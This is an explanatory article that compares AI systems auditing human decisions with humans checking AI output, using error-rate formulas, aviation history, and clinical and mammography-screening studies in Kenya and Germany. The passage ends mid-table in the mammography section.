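# AI that audits human decisions compared with humans who check AI decisions

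## Two directions of checking and how to compare them

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) for important decisions usually keep a person in the process. In most cases, a model proposes or makes the decision and a person checks it. For example, a loan officer reads a model's recommendation before signing, or a moderator reviews a post that software has removed. In the reverse arrangement, a person decides and a model checks for mistakes. The two arrangements work quite differently, but either would satisfy a rule that requires only a human in the loop.

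Phone dictation is an everyday example of human-checks-AI, the usual arrangement. The software writes the message, and the sender reads it and corrects any wrong words before sending it. A spelling checker is a familiar example of the reverse, AI-checks-human, in which the writer chooses the words and the software underlines the ones that look wrong. The underline is a flag, a signal that a particular human decision may be mistaken. An underline beneath a correctly spelled surname is a false alarm. People who see too many false alarms start to dismiss every warning, including the correct ones, a habit engineers call alert fatigue.

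The choice between the two arrangements affects how many errors get through, who can answer for a wrong decision, and how much harm a misaligned model could do. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. We start with accuracy because it depends on a few rates that experimenters can measure.

### Three choices that the labels run together

Two checks with the same label, whether "AI audits humans" or "humans check AI", can differ in who judges first, who has the final say, and which cases get a second look. Anyone who sets up a check has to choose all three.

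Order matters because whoever judges second may already know the first answer, and knowing it pulls their judgement the same way. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it can affect a model that reads a doctor's notes as well as a doctor who reads a model's output. Blind review removes the effect by having the checker judge the case before seeing the first decision, and only then compare the two. A person reviewing blind must work every case in full, which loses most of the labour the model saves, whereas a model needs little more than another run of the software.

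When an AI checks a person's decision, either one can have the final say. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested a tool named AI Consult in Nairobi clinics, where a clinician must acknowledge a red warning but may overrule it. In professional tennis, the setting of *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024), the verdict of the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system replaces the umpire's call. Having the formal final say may also mean little in practice. BrainFacts, in *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, describes hiring research in which reminding users that the final decision was theirs did not reduce over-reliance on the tool.

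Cost mostly decides which cases get a second look. AI Consult reviews every visit. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, the breast-screening software has a "safety net" that raises an alert only when the radiologist has read a scan as normal and the model is confident that it is suspicious. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulates two ways of rationing checks on American food-assistance payments. With a statistical risk score, the reviewer searches the whole case, at an assumed ten minutes per category of information. With a language model's flag, the reviewer verifies one discrepancy, at an assumed five minutes per flag. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) proposes a method for choosing which parts of an AI assessment of a long document a person should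 redo on a fixed budget, with the person keeping authority over the final decision.

| Arrangement | Who judges first | Who has the final say | Which cases get a second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | Clinician | Clinician | Every visit, at set points in the record |
| Mammography safety net | Radiologist | Radiologists | Scans read as normal that the model rates as clearly suspicious |
| Tennis line review | Umpire or line judge | Ball-tracking system | Calls that a player challenges |
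| Automated content removal | Model | Human moderator | Mostly removals that the user appeals |

Tennis and content removal share a weakness, although they are labelled as opposite directions of checking. In both, the people affected by decisions choose which ones get checked, so a mistake that nobody contests stands.

### Where the reverse arrangement came from

Wiener and Curry (1980) drew this distinction for cockpits in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA memorandum. They observed that people used the word "automation" for autopilots and similar equipment, although every cockpit warning system is also automation because it performs a monitoring task. They treated control and monitoring as independent dimensions, so a designer can automate more of either without changing the other. The pilot monitors the computer when control is automated, and the computer monitors the pilot when monitoring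 is automated. In their diagram, little automation of either kind is associated with high workload and fatigue, and a great deal of it with boredom, complacency and reduced competence.

The accidents they summarised include failures in both directions, with people monitoring machines and machines monitoring people. In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light, did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and flew into the ground. In another case the captain landed despite three correct ground-proximity warnings, crossed the runway threshold 61 knots too fast, and overran the far end. The crew of a Texas International DC-9 at Denver made the opposite mistake. They believed a false stall warning at about 150 knots, abandoned the take-off and overran the runway, even though both pilots had met false stall warnings before.

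Wiener and Curry judged the ground-proximity system very favourably on balance. Terrain-strike accidents had fallen dramatically since Congress mandated it in 1974, although pilots still denounced its false alarms. But they worried that warnings were accumulating. Designers had tended to add one after each serious accident, and by 1980 a Boeing 747 carried 455 warnings and cautions, against 188 on the older 707. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be.

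Medical programmers faced the same choice a few years later. The expert systems of the time, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge, took in the facts of a case and issued a recommendation. *ATTENDING* (Miller, 1983) describes a program that instead took in an anaesthetist's plan for a patient and wrote a critique of it in prose. The program had to explore other ways of managing the patient and weigh their risks and benefits, which required a good deal of medical knowledge. Miller argued that physicians might accept a critic more readily than a program that in effect told them what to do, and that critiquing might avoid certain social and medicolegal drawbacks. *Medical Plan-Analysis*, his second paper that year, reports experimental use of the program in teaching anaesthesia residents. At Stanford, Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe adapted ONCOCIN, a program that advised on cancer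 chemotherapy, to critique the physician's own plan too.

These early arguments concerned acceptance and liability more than error rates. A later technical introduction from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, adds a practical argument. It defines a critiquing system as software that critiques a user's partial or final solution to a problem. Such software can work with limited knowledge, which suits open-ended problems and users who insist on making the decision themselves. The argument is limited but sound, because a program that can detect only some kinds of mistakes is still useful for catching those, while a program that produces the whole plan has to get all of it right.

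*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) reports a study of blood bank technologists, who identify the antibodies in patients' blood. One group used a critiquing system and another had no support. Across four test cases, the group with the system misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005). Performance also tended to improve on a case that the system's knowledge did not fully cover, the kind of case where automated advice usually does the most damage.

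Comparing a checker with no help doesn't show whether a checker is better than an assistant. The same group tested this in a pilot study with 32 certified technologists, which Guerlain, Smith and colleagues published in 1996 as *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (reissued online in 2020). One version of the program completed subtasks whenever the technologist asked. The other critiqued technologists as they did the analysis themselves. The version that completed subtasks led to 29% more errors than the one that critiqued. The study was small, and it only approximates humans checking AI, because the automated version did parts of the job instead of proposing a whole answer for review. But it does compare the two roles for the computer on the same task. The 1995 paper's explanation is that people who have done the work themselves have a basis for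 judging the computer's reasoning.

### The error rate of each arrangement

Whether that advantage carries over to other tasks depends on a few rates, and it helps to write them down.

Start with AI-checks-human. Let h be the share of cases that the person gets wrong before any check. The model flags a share s of those errors, and the person accepts a share a of the right flags and changes the decision. The check therefore repairs a fraction s·a of the errors and leaves h(1 − s·a). It also does some damage. Among the 1 − h of cases that the person got right, the model raises a false alarm at rate f, and the person gives in to a share b of these, turning a right decision into a wrong one. Adding the two parts gives:

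Final error (AI-checks-human) = h(1 − s·a) + (1 − h)·f·b

Human-checks-AI needs fewer symbols, because the person both finds the error and corrects it. Let m be the model's error rate, d the share of its errors that the person corrects, and r the share of its right outputs that the person wrongly overrides:

Final error (human-checks-AI) = m(1 − d) + (1 − m)·r

Among the aviation accidents, the captain who flew on through three warnings is a case of low a, the Denver crew is a case of b, and the crew near Miami is a case of low d. Design choices also affect these values. Where the machine's decision is final, as in tennis, a and b both equal 1 on the calls it reviews. Coverage limits s or d, because a check that reaches a random fifth of decisions cannot repair more than a fifth of the errors.

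The formulas simplify by giving every error the same weight, so a missed cancer counts as much as an unnecessary follow-up scan. They also treat every accepted flag as leading to the right answer. This is true when there are only two options, but when there are more, a doctor who drops one wrong diagnosis may well pick another wrong one.

A check is worth having on accuracy alone when it repairs more than it spoils. For AI-checks-human the condition is h·s·a > (1 − h)·f·b. What matters here is the ratio of a to b, which measures how well the person tells good flags from bad ones. The other ingredient is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right:

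Positive predictive value = h·s / (h·s + (1 − h)·f)

### A worked example

Suppose a person gets 10% of decisions wrong (h = 0.10). The model flags 60% of the errors (s = 0.6) and 5% of the correct decisions (f = 0.05). The person accepts half of the correct flags (a = 0.5) and a tenth of the false ones (b = 0.1).

Out of 1,000 decisions, 100 are wrong. The model flags 60 of those and the person fixes 30, which leaves 70 errors. The model also flags 45 of the 900 right decisions, and the person wrongly changes an average of 4.5 of those. That makes 74.5 errors in total, or 7.45% of decisions. Of the model's 105 flags, 60 (57%) are correct. A fairly good checker produces three false alarms for every four correct flags here because right decisions are so much more common than wrong ones.

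The acceptance rate, the share of all flags after which the person changes the decision, is 33%. A manager who saw only that figure might conclude that staff were ignoring the tool and order them to follow it. If staff accepted every flag, they would fix all 60 flagged errors but also make 45 right decisions wrong, and the final error would rise to 8.5%. If they accepted all the right flags and none of the wrong ones, it would fall to 4%. The manager should want staff to get better at telling right flags from wrong ones, and an instruction to comply more often does not help them do that.

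If the person instead checks the model, correcting 30% of its errors and wrongly overriding 2% of its right outputs (d = 0.3, r = 0.02), the final error is 0.02 + 0.68m. This equals the 7.45% error reached when the AI checks the person if the model's own error rate, m, is almost exactly 8%. Below that rate, having the person check the model gives fewer errors. In this example, a model that errs about a fifth less often than the person is good enough to take over the first decision.

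With the same figures, the human check produces more errors than leaving the model alone when m is below 6.25%, because the person overrides more right answers than wrong ones. At m = 5%, the checked output is wrong 5.4% of the time. An organisation might still want the person there for accountability or to guard against rare disasters, but it could not justify the check by the average error rate.

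The 8% threshold depends heavily on s and a. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, the model flags 80% of the errors it can detect, 80% of its flags are right, and staff who review a right flag correct the error 80% of the time. At those rates, 64% of detectable errors are corrected. If the example used the same rates, with every error detectable and every false flag dismissed, AI-checks-human would have a final error rate of 3.6%. Letting the model decide first would then make sense only if it erred on fewer than about 2.4% of cases. The simulation's rates are assumptions, chosen as plausible for a system that Chohlas-Wood describes as largely unproven.

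### When both make the same mistakes

Checking helps only when the checker is right and the decider is wrong. If a person and a model tend to err on the same cases, a second look adds less than either one's accuracy would suggest. This can happen when both rely on the same evidence. In the food-assistance example, the caseworker and the language model read the same file, so neither will find a job that the applicant never disclosed. Chohlas-Wood therefore assumes that the model detects none of these omissions. If half of all errors were such omissions, a checker that flagged 80% of the other errors would have an s of only 0.4.

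Correlated errors lower s in one arrangement and d in the other. In the worked example, halving s to 0.3 raises the final error of AI-checks-human to 8.95% and moves the break-even point for the model up to about 10%. Cutting d to 0.1 while s stays at 0.6 moves the break-even point down to about 6%. With both changes, it is 7.9%, close to its original value, although both arrangements are less accurate than before. Correlated errors are therefore a reason to expect less of checking in general, and they favour one direction only if they weaken one checker more than the other.

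*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines software that helps people review requests for rulings against defendants who have not responded. It suggests that users and the assistant may make different errors and so correct each other. In a random sample of 92 requests, the paper's audit found six with defects serious enough for rejection. The court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements that the audit covered.

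A stripped-down case shows why direction alone cannot decide the matter. Let a person and a model each judge a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer, with error rates h and m, and let both be wrong on a share c of cases. On those cases they agree, nobody notices anything, and the error stands. They disagree on a share h + m − 2c. If whoever settles the disagreements gets a share q of them right, then:

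Final error = c + (1 − q)(h + m − 2c)

Swapping h and m doesn't change this expression, so the final error is the same whichever judgement the organisation calls the decision and whichever it calls the check. With h = 0.10, m = 0.08 and q = 0.7, the final error is 5.7% if the errors are independent and 7.0% if half of the model's errors fall on cases that the person also gets wrong. Any advantage for one direction has to come from factors the symmetrical case leaves out, mainly that people judge differently once they have seen a machine's answer or know that one is coming.

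### How the machine changes the person

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on its lack of output, despite other evidence. When humans check AI, it lowers d because the person lets wrong outputs through. When AI checks humans, it raises b if the person gives in to a false alarm. It also does harm when the AI raises no flag, because the decision starts to look verified.

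AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports an experiment in which nurses rated their concern about intensive-care patients from 1 to 10, with and without AI predictions. Compared with working unaided, the nurses were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. The misleading predictions in effect created correlated errors, because nurses who would have judged a case correctly on their own made the same mistake as the model.

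AI assistance can introduce new errors and still prevent many more. BrainFacts describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI images. AI assistance raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes.

Automation bias is easy to confuse with anchoring, because both leave the second judge too close to the first answer. Anchoring does not require a machine, since a colleague's opinion can have the same effect. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used a design that can separate the two. Education experts reviewed identical student work alongside a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. If the score pulls reviewers towards it under both labels, that is anchoring, and any extra pull under the AI label is a response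 to the machine itself. The distinction matters in practice because blind review removes both effects at the moment of judgement, while training people to distrust software would address only automation bias.

When humans check AI, d may also depend on m. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, who put in more effort, spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to accept the AI's preferred candidate automatically. The formula shows how this can happen. If a model's error rate falls from 8% to 6%, but its reviewers relax and correct 5% of its errors instead of 30%, the final error rate rises slightly, from 7.4% to 7.6%. Wiener and Curry suspected something similar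 in 1980, when they wrote that equipment of middling reliability might be the most insidious kind, because it works well enough for operators to relax but still fails often enough to need their attention.

The person's error rate can also shift when an AI checks their decisions. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* finds that tennis umpires called close balls in more often once Hawk-Eye could review them, so they made fewer mistakes on balls that landed in and more on balls that landed out. A value of h measured before review begins may not hold afterwards, so a fair trial has to compare people who work under review with people who do not.

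## Kenyan clinics: a language model that reviews clinicians' decisions

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has twice compared clinicians who had AI Consult, a language model that reviews their decisions, with clinicians who did not. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years, spend a supervised year in practice and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. They treat everything from infant fevers to high blood pressure, often with no specialist to ask. In both studies, clinicians who had the tool made better documented decisions, but neither study established that their patients did better.

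### How AI Consult works

Penda's clinicians type their notes into an electronic record, which has separate fields for the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, tests, the diagnosis and medicines. When a clinician fills in one of these fields and clicks out of it, the software sends everything entered so far, without the patient's identifying details, to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. It also sends standing instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise treatment guidelines and give examples of problems that deserve each level of warning. The model returns a colour showing the level of warning, a reason for it and an action to consider.

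A green tick means the model found no concern. The clinician can open or ignore a yellow bell. A red warning opens in a window, and the clinician must acknowledge it but may overrule it. If the clinician changes something, the model checks the notes again, and the red warning usually turns yellow or green once the problem is fixed.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test showed low haemoglobin and very small red cells. The model flagged the anaemia, and the clinician added it to the diagnosis. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case from Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high.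 She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the suggestions helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

Both alerts relied on a number that was already in the record. AI Consult cannot examine patients, so it cannot take account of information missing from the notes. Korom and colleagues describe three safety incidents in which the tool could not have changed the outcome, because nobody had entered the necessary detail or the patient had left early.

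### Why Penda stopped waiting for clinicians to ask

Version 1 of the tool, which Penda introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button and chose a type of feedback. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) used system logs to show that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Korom and colleagues put adoption at about 60%. In interviews, some clinicians told Obong’o's team they used the tool only for complex or ambiguous cases. This is a poor way to choose which cases to check, because a clinician who is wrong but confident has no reason to request feedback.

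In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which a clinician had requested the most detailed feedback. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the responses (7.8%), although an earlier Penda audit of 100 cases had found none. Clinicians at least partly followed 58% of the potentially harmful recommendations, but only 22% of the beneficial ones.

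In the error formulas, b is therefore well above a, which would make the check do more harm than good if harmful advice were common, but it was not. The advice reduced a risk to the patient in 118 visits, and harmful advice reached the final notes in 67. The gap in uptake may also be partly an artefact. The researchers reviewed the harmful responses with the most serious ratings and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following a good correction takes work.

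Version 2, from January 2025, checks every visit without being asked. Penda then had to decide when the tool should interrupt and how often.

Penda first tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan and would have had to change it in front of the patient. Checking after each field solved this only for clinicians who typed during the visit. Some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, and Penda had to coach them to stop doing this. Responses also had to be fast for the same reason, so Penda chose GPT-4o over slower models that reason at length before answering, and re-engineered the software until responses took less than three seconds on average.

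The thresholds for a red alert took longer to get right. Early versions raised red alerts over missing information that Penda did not routinely collect, including some details of patients' history and children's blood pressure. Testers saw immediately that a low threshold produced too many alerts and risked alert fatigue. Because of a software fault, acknowledging a red alert also counted as finishing a field, which triggered a new check on half-written notes and often another red alert. Penda corrected the fault and adjusted the thresholds, mostly by rewriting the model's instructions and examples. It added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

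Clinicians still left many red alerts unresolved. Penda tracked this with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in any category was red. It also ran the tool silently for a comparison group of clinicians who could not see the alerts. In the first weeks the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made very little difference. Managers then began coaching the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate in this group fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at 40%.

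A target like this can backfire, because a clinician can clear a red alert just by rewording the notes, without treating the patient differently. Penda had at least checked a sample of red alerts first and found them generally good. The colours were also useful because they tracked real differences in quality. Independent physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the model's final rating of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green, so even a green rating should not reassure anyone very much.

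### The 2025 quality-improvement study

The physicians' ratings come from Penda's first comparison, which ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, although the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. OpenAI lists 20,859 visits with the tool where the paper lists 20,589, so the higher total, which doesn't affect the results, probably comes from swapping two digits in that count.

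OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about a tool. They scored history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. They also made 32% fewer errors in history-taking and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

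These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error every 18 visits and one treatment error every 14. Together, the relative and absolute figures imply that the physicians found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and treatment errors in about 57%. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that the unusually high error rates without the tool and a non-standard measure of diagnostic error may have inflated the reductions.

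The ratings were also noisy. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment was wrong scored 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such noise usually makes a difference between groups harder to detect rather than creating one. A more serious problem is that the physicians judged notes and never saw patients. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, against 490 for their colleagues, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Grading by OpenAI's models GPT-4.1 and o3 showed larger reductions in treatment errors (21.5% and 19.1%) than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge one possible reason: clinicians whose notes a language model checks all day may start writing them to suit language models.

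The study tested the tool and the coaching together. In the first month, before the coaching began, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool and diagnostic errors 6% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. Clinicians also spent longer on visits with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

Ten of the study's 18 authors worked for Penda, which built the tool, and seven for OpenAI, which sells the model inside it. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis and reporting. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much those interests could have shaped the main result, but people with a stake in the result still chose the raters and decided what counted as an error.

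#### Deaths and ignored alerts

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven in the group with the tool and five in the group without it. One patient died in each group. The patient in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The model was running silently and had raised several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but nobody saw them. The patient in the group with the tool was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The model had recommended oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing. This was early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably and the software did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so the investigators could not tell whether the clinician saw the recommendations.

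The reviewers judged that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths. In three cases in the group with the tool, including the infant's, the clinician did not see or did not act on an alert that would probably have prevented or reduced harm. In three others, the model missed the problem, such as a prescription for a drug unsuitable in the first three months of pregnancy. The reviewers found no case in which the model's advice caused harm. Twelve reports are too few to compare the groups.

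#### Learning to avoid the alerts

Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which the model's first response was red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the group without the tool. Korom and colleagues conclude that the clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the model pointed them out. If so, counting only the alerts that clinicians accepted would miss some of the tool's benefit.

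The drop in alerts would equally be expected if clinicians had learned to write notes that the model doesn't flag. That could include good habits, such as recording every vital sign, as well as phrases that merely prevent an alert. The first red alerts about treatment also fell, which is harder to explain by fuller notes alone. Switching the tool off for some experienced users and having physicians assess their care would help to show whether the care had improved or only the notes had changed.

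### The randomised trial

Penda's second comparison, which followed patients, was reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the research. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

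The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool. Because failures were rare, 0.77 means roughly 23% fewer of them. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, which means slightly higher odds of failure with the tool.

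Both figures can be correct, because the trial randomised clinicians and the clinicians worked in different places. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but 9% of those in the control group. Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. If some clinics see sicker patients, the group with more of those patients will have more failures whatever the tool does. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

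| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 18 failures in 600 (3%) | 12 failures in 300 (4%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 3 failures in 400 (0.75%) | 7 failures in 700 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 21 failures in 1,000 (2.1%) | 19 failures in 1,000 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, yet the total is higher with it because 60% of its patients come from Clinic A, where failures are more common. The trial adjusts for such differences by allowing each clinic and each clinician a different underlying failure rate. The adjusted estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but these results are not independent of each other because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

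The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it does not establish whether the odds of failure fell or rose, because its interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial's estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

The quality of the notes differed more clearly. The panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for each of the three.

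### What happened to 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and how clinicians responded. It judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases and mostly so in another 42.4%. It called 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and was neutral about the rest. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

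The 92% of alerts with sound advice is not the positive predictive value, because advice to recheck a child's breathing can be appropriate even if the clinician's original decision was right. The panel's judgment of how clinicians responded is better evidence of what the alerts could have achieved. It found the response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 195 cases, rejected it in 232 and followed it in part in the other 573. Even if the panel had objected to every full acceptance and every rejection, at least 289 of its objections must concern advice followed in part. So in at least half of the cases of partial compliance, the panel thought the clinician had left out something that mattered.

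Older prescribing software, by comparison, uses fixed rules to warn doctors when they prescribe two drugs known to interact. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of such warnings and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them on average, with rates in individual studies from 55.4% to 95.7%.

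Whether AI Consult did better than the older drug-warning software depends on how one counts partial compliance. Penda's clinicians overrode only 23% of red alerts if partial compliance counts as acceptance, but 80.5% if only full compliance does, which is almost exactly the rate for the older software. The tasks also differ, because a drug warning usually involves one change, whereas a red alert may include several recommendations. An optimistic reading is that clinicians at least engaged with most red alerts, while prescribers who click past four in five drug warnings may not be engaging with them.

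An override rate, like an acceptance rate, counts good and bad decisions together. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides were inappropriate, and researchers had no consistent measure of alert fatigue. The Kenyan trial is more informative because the same physicians judged both the advice and the response. It still cannot show whether clinicians ignored good advice because earlier alerts had tired them, they were short of time or they disagreed.

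### Why better decisions did not show up in patients' outcomes

The notes may have improved more than the care. The software let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of what the panel rated may have been the model's own writing. The researchers found little change in the specific actions they examined. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever in the tool group and 79% in the control group, and newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% and 5.5% of eligible patients, respectively. Some of these comparisons involve few patients, and at least one habit seems to have changed, since spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents per patient it cost to run the model.

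Partial adherence must have weakened whatever effect the tool had. The trial added no incentives to use it, whereas the 2025 study found clear reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors only after the coaching began. The two groups may also have been more alike than the design intended. Clinicians in both groups shared clinics and could talk to each other, and any of them could have used version 1 during 2024. If using the tool builds lasting habits, some of the control group may already have formed them.

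Agweyu and colleagues suggest in their trial report that high standards at Penda left little room for improvement. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, and an earlier rule-based system and other quality work had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 study, in which physicians found a treatment error in more than half of visits without the tool. Both can be true if most of what the physicians counted as errors causes no harm that a patient would notice within two weeks.

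Much of primary care consists of illnesses that clear up anyway, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Prescribing an antibiotic for a cold is a treatment error, but the cold still goes away. Patients may even prefer the error. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Most of the benefit of catching anaemia or high blood pressure also comes long after day 14.

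The trial had to detect a small difference, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 57% of visits contain a treatment error and 2% end in treatment failure. Even if every failure came from such an error, only about one error in 28 would lead to a failure. The 2025 study found that the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If those errors were as dangerous as the average one, preventing them would reduce failures from 20 per 1,000 visits to about 17.5. The true benefit could be larger, because red alerts are meant for the most serious problems, or smaller, because many failures have nothing to do with the clinician's decision.

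The trial was far too small to detect a change of that size. The researchers had planned for 9,000 patients, enough to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%. With the same statistical power and clustering assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.75% would take roughly 140,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, gave Michigan Public a similar figure, about 139,000, for detecting a meaningful difference. It is also still unclear whether older alert systems help patients, after decades of use. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan's review measured clinical outcomes, and *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review with searches up to the end of 2024, calls the effect of drug-interaction software on patients unproven. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, enough for a trial of 140,000 patients. The hard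 part would be telephoning each patient twice and finding physicians to judge every reported failure.

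## Breast screening: AI before, beside and after the radiologist

Breast screening avoids two of the difficulties that Penda's researchers faced. Programmes screen enough women to detect small differences, and a biopsy usually settles whether a suspicious scan showed cancer. Researchers have also tried AI at almost every stage of the process, so the stages can be compared within a single task.

### How double reading works

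Screening programmes take breast X-rays, called mammograms, of women who have no symptoms. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each woman's images, which is called double reading. In Germany they read independently, and if either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. The British equivalent is arbitration, which some centres use only when the two readers disagree and others use for every scan that either reader wants to act on. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound and perhaps a biopsy.

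Very few women who are screened have breast cancer. The German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covered 461,818 women. Out of every 1,000, about 118 had their mammograms sent to a consensus conference, 42 came back for tests and 6 had cancer.

A cancer that everyone misses at screening may be diagnosed before the next screening round, as an interval cancer. Interval cancers are often more aggressive than those found at screening. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), an estimated 20% to 30% of them could have been spotted on the previous mammogram. They also matter for judging any check on radiologists, because a study that ends soon after the screening appointment can't count the cancers that radiologists and software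 both missed.

### PRAIM: both directions in one product

PRAIM tested software from the German company Vara, which employed some of the study's authors. One of the software's models picks out scans that look highly suspicious, and another picks out those that look very safe. The first is used for the safety net described earlier, which checks a radiologist's unaided decision that a scan is normal. An alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the alert.

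| Safety net in the AI group | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 260,739 | |
| Scans that triggered the safety net | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Alerts shown to a radiologist | 2,233 | 56% |
| Alerts the radiologist accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Women recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancers diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

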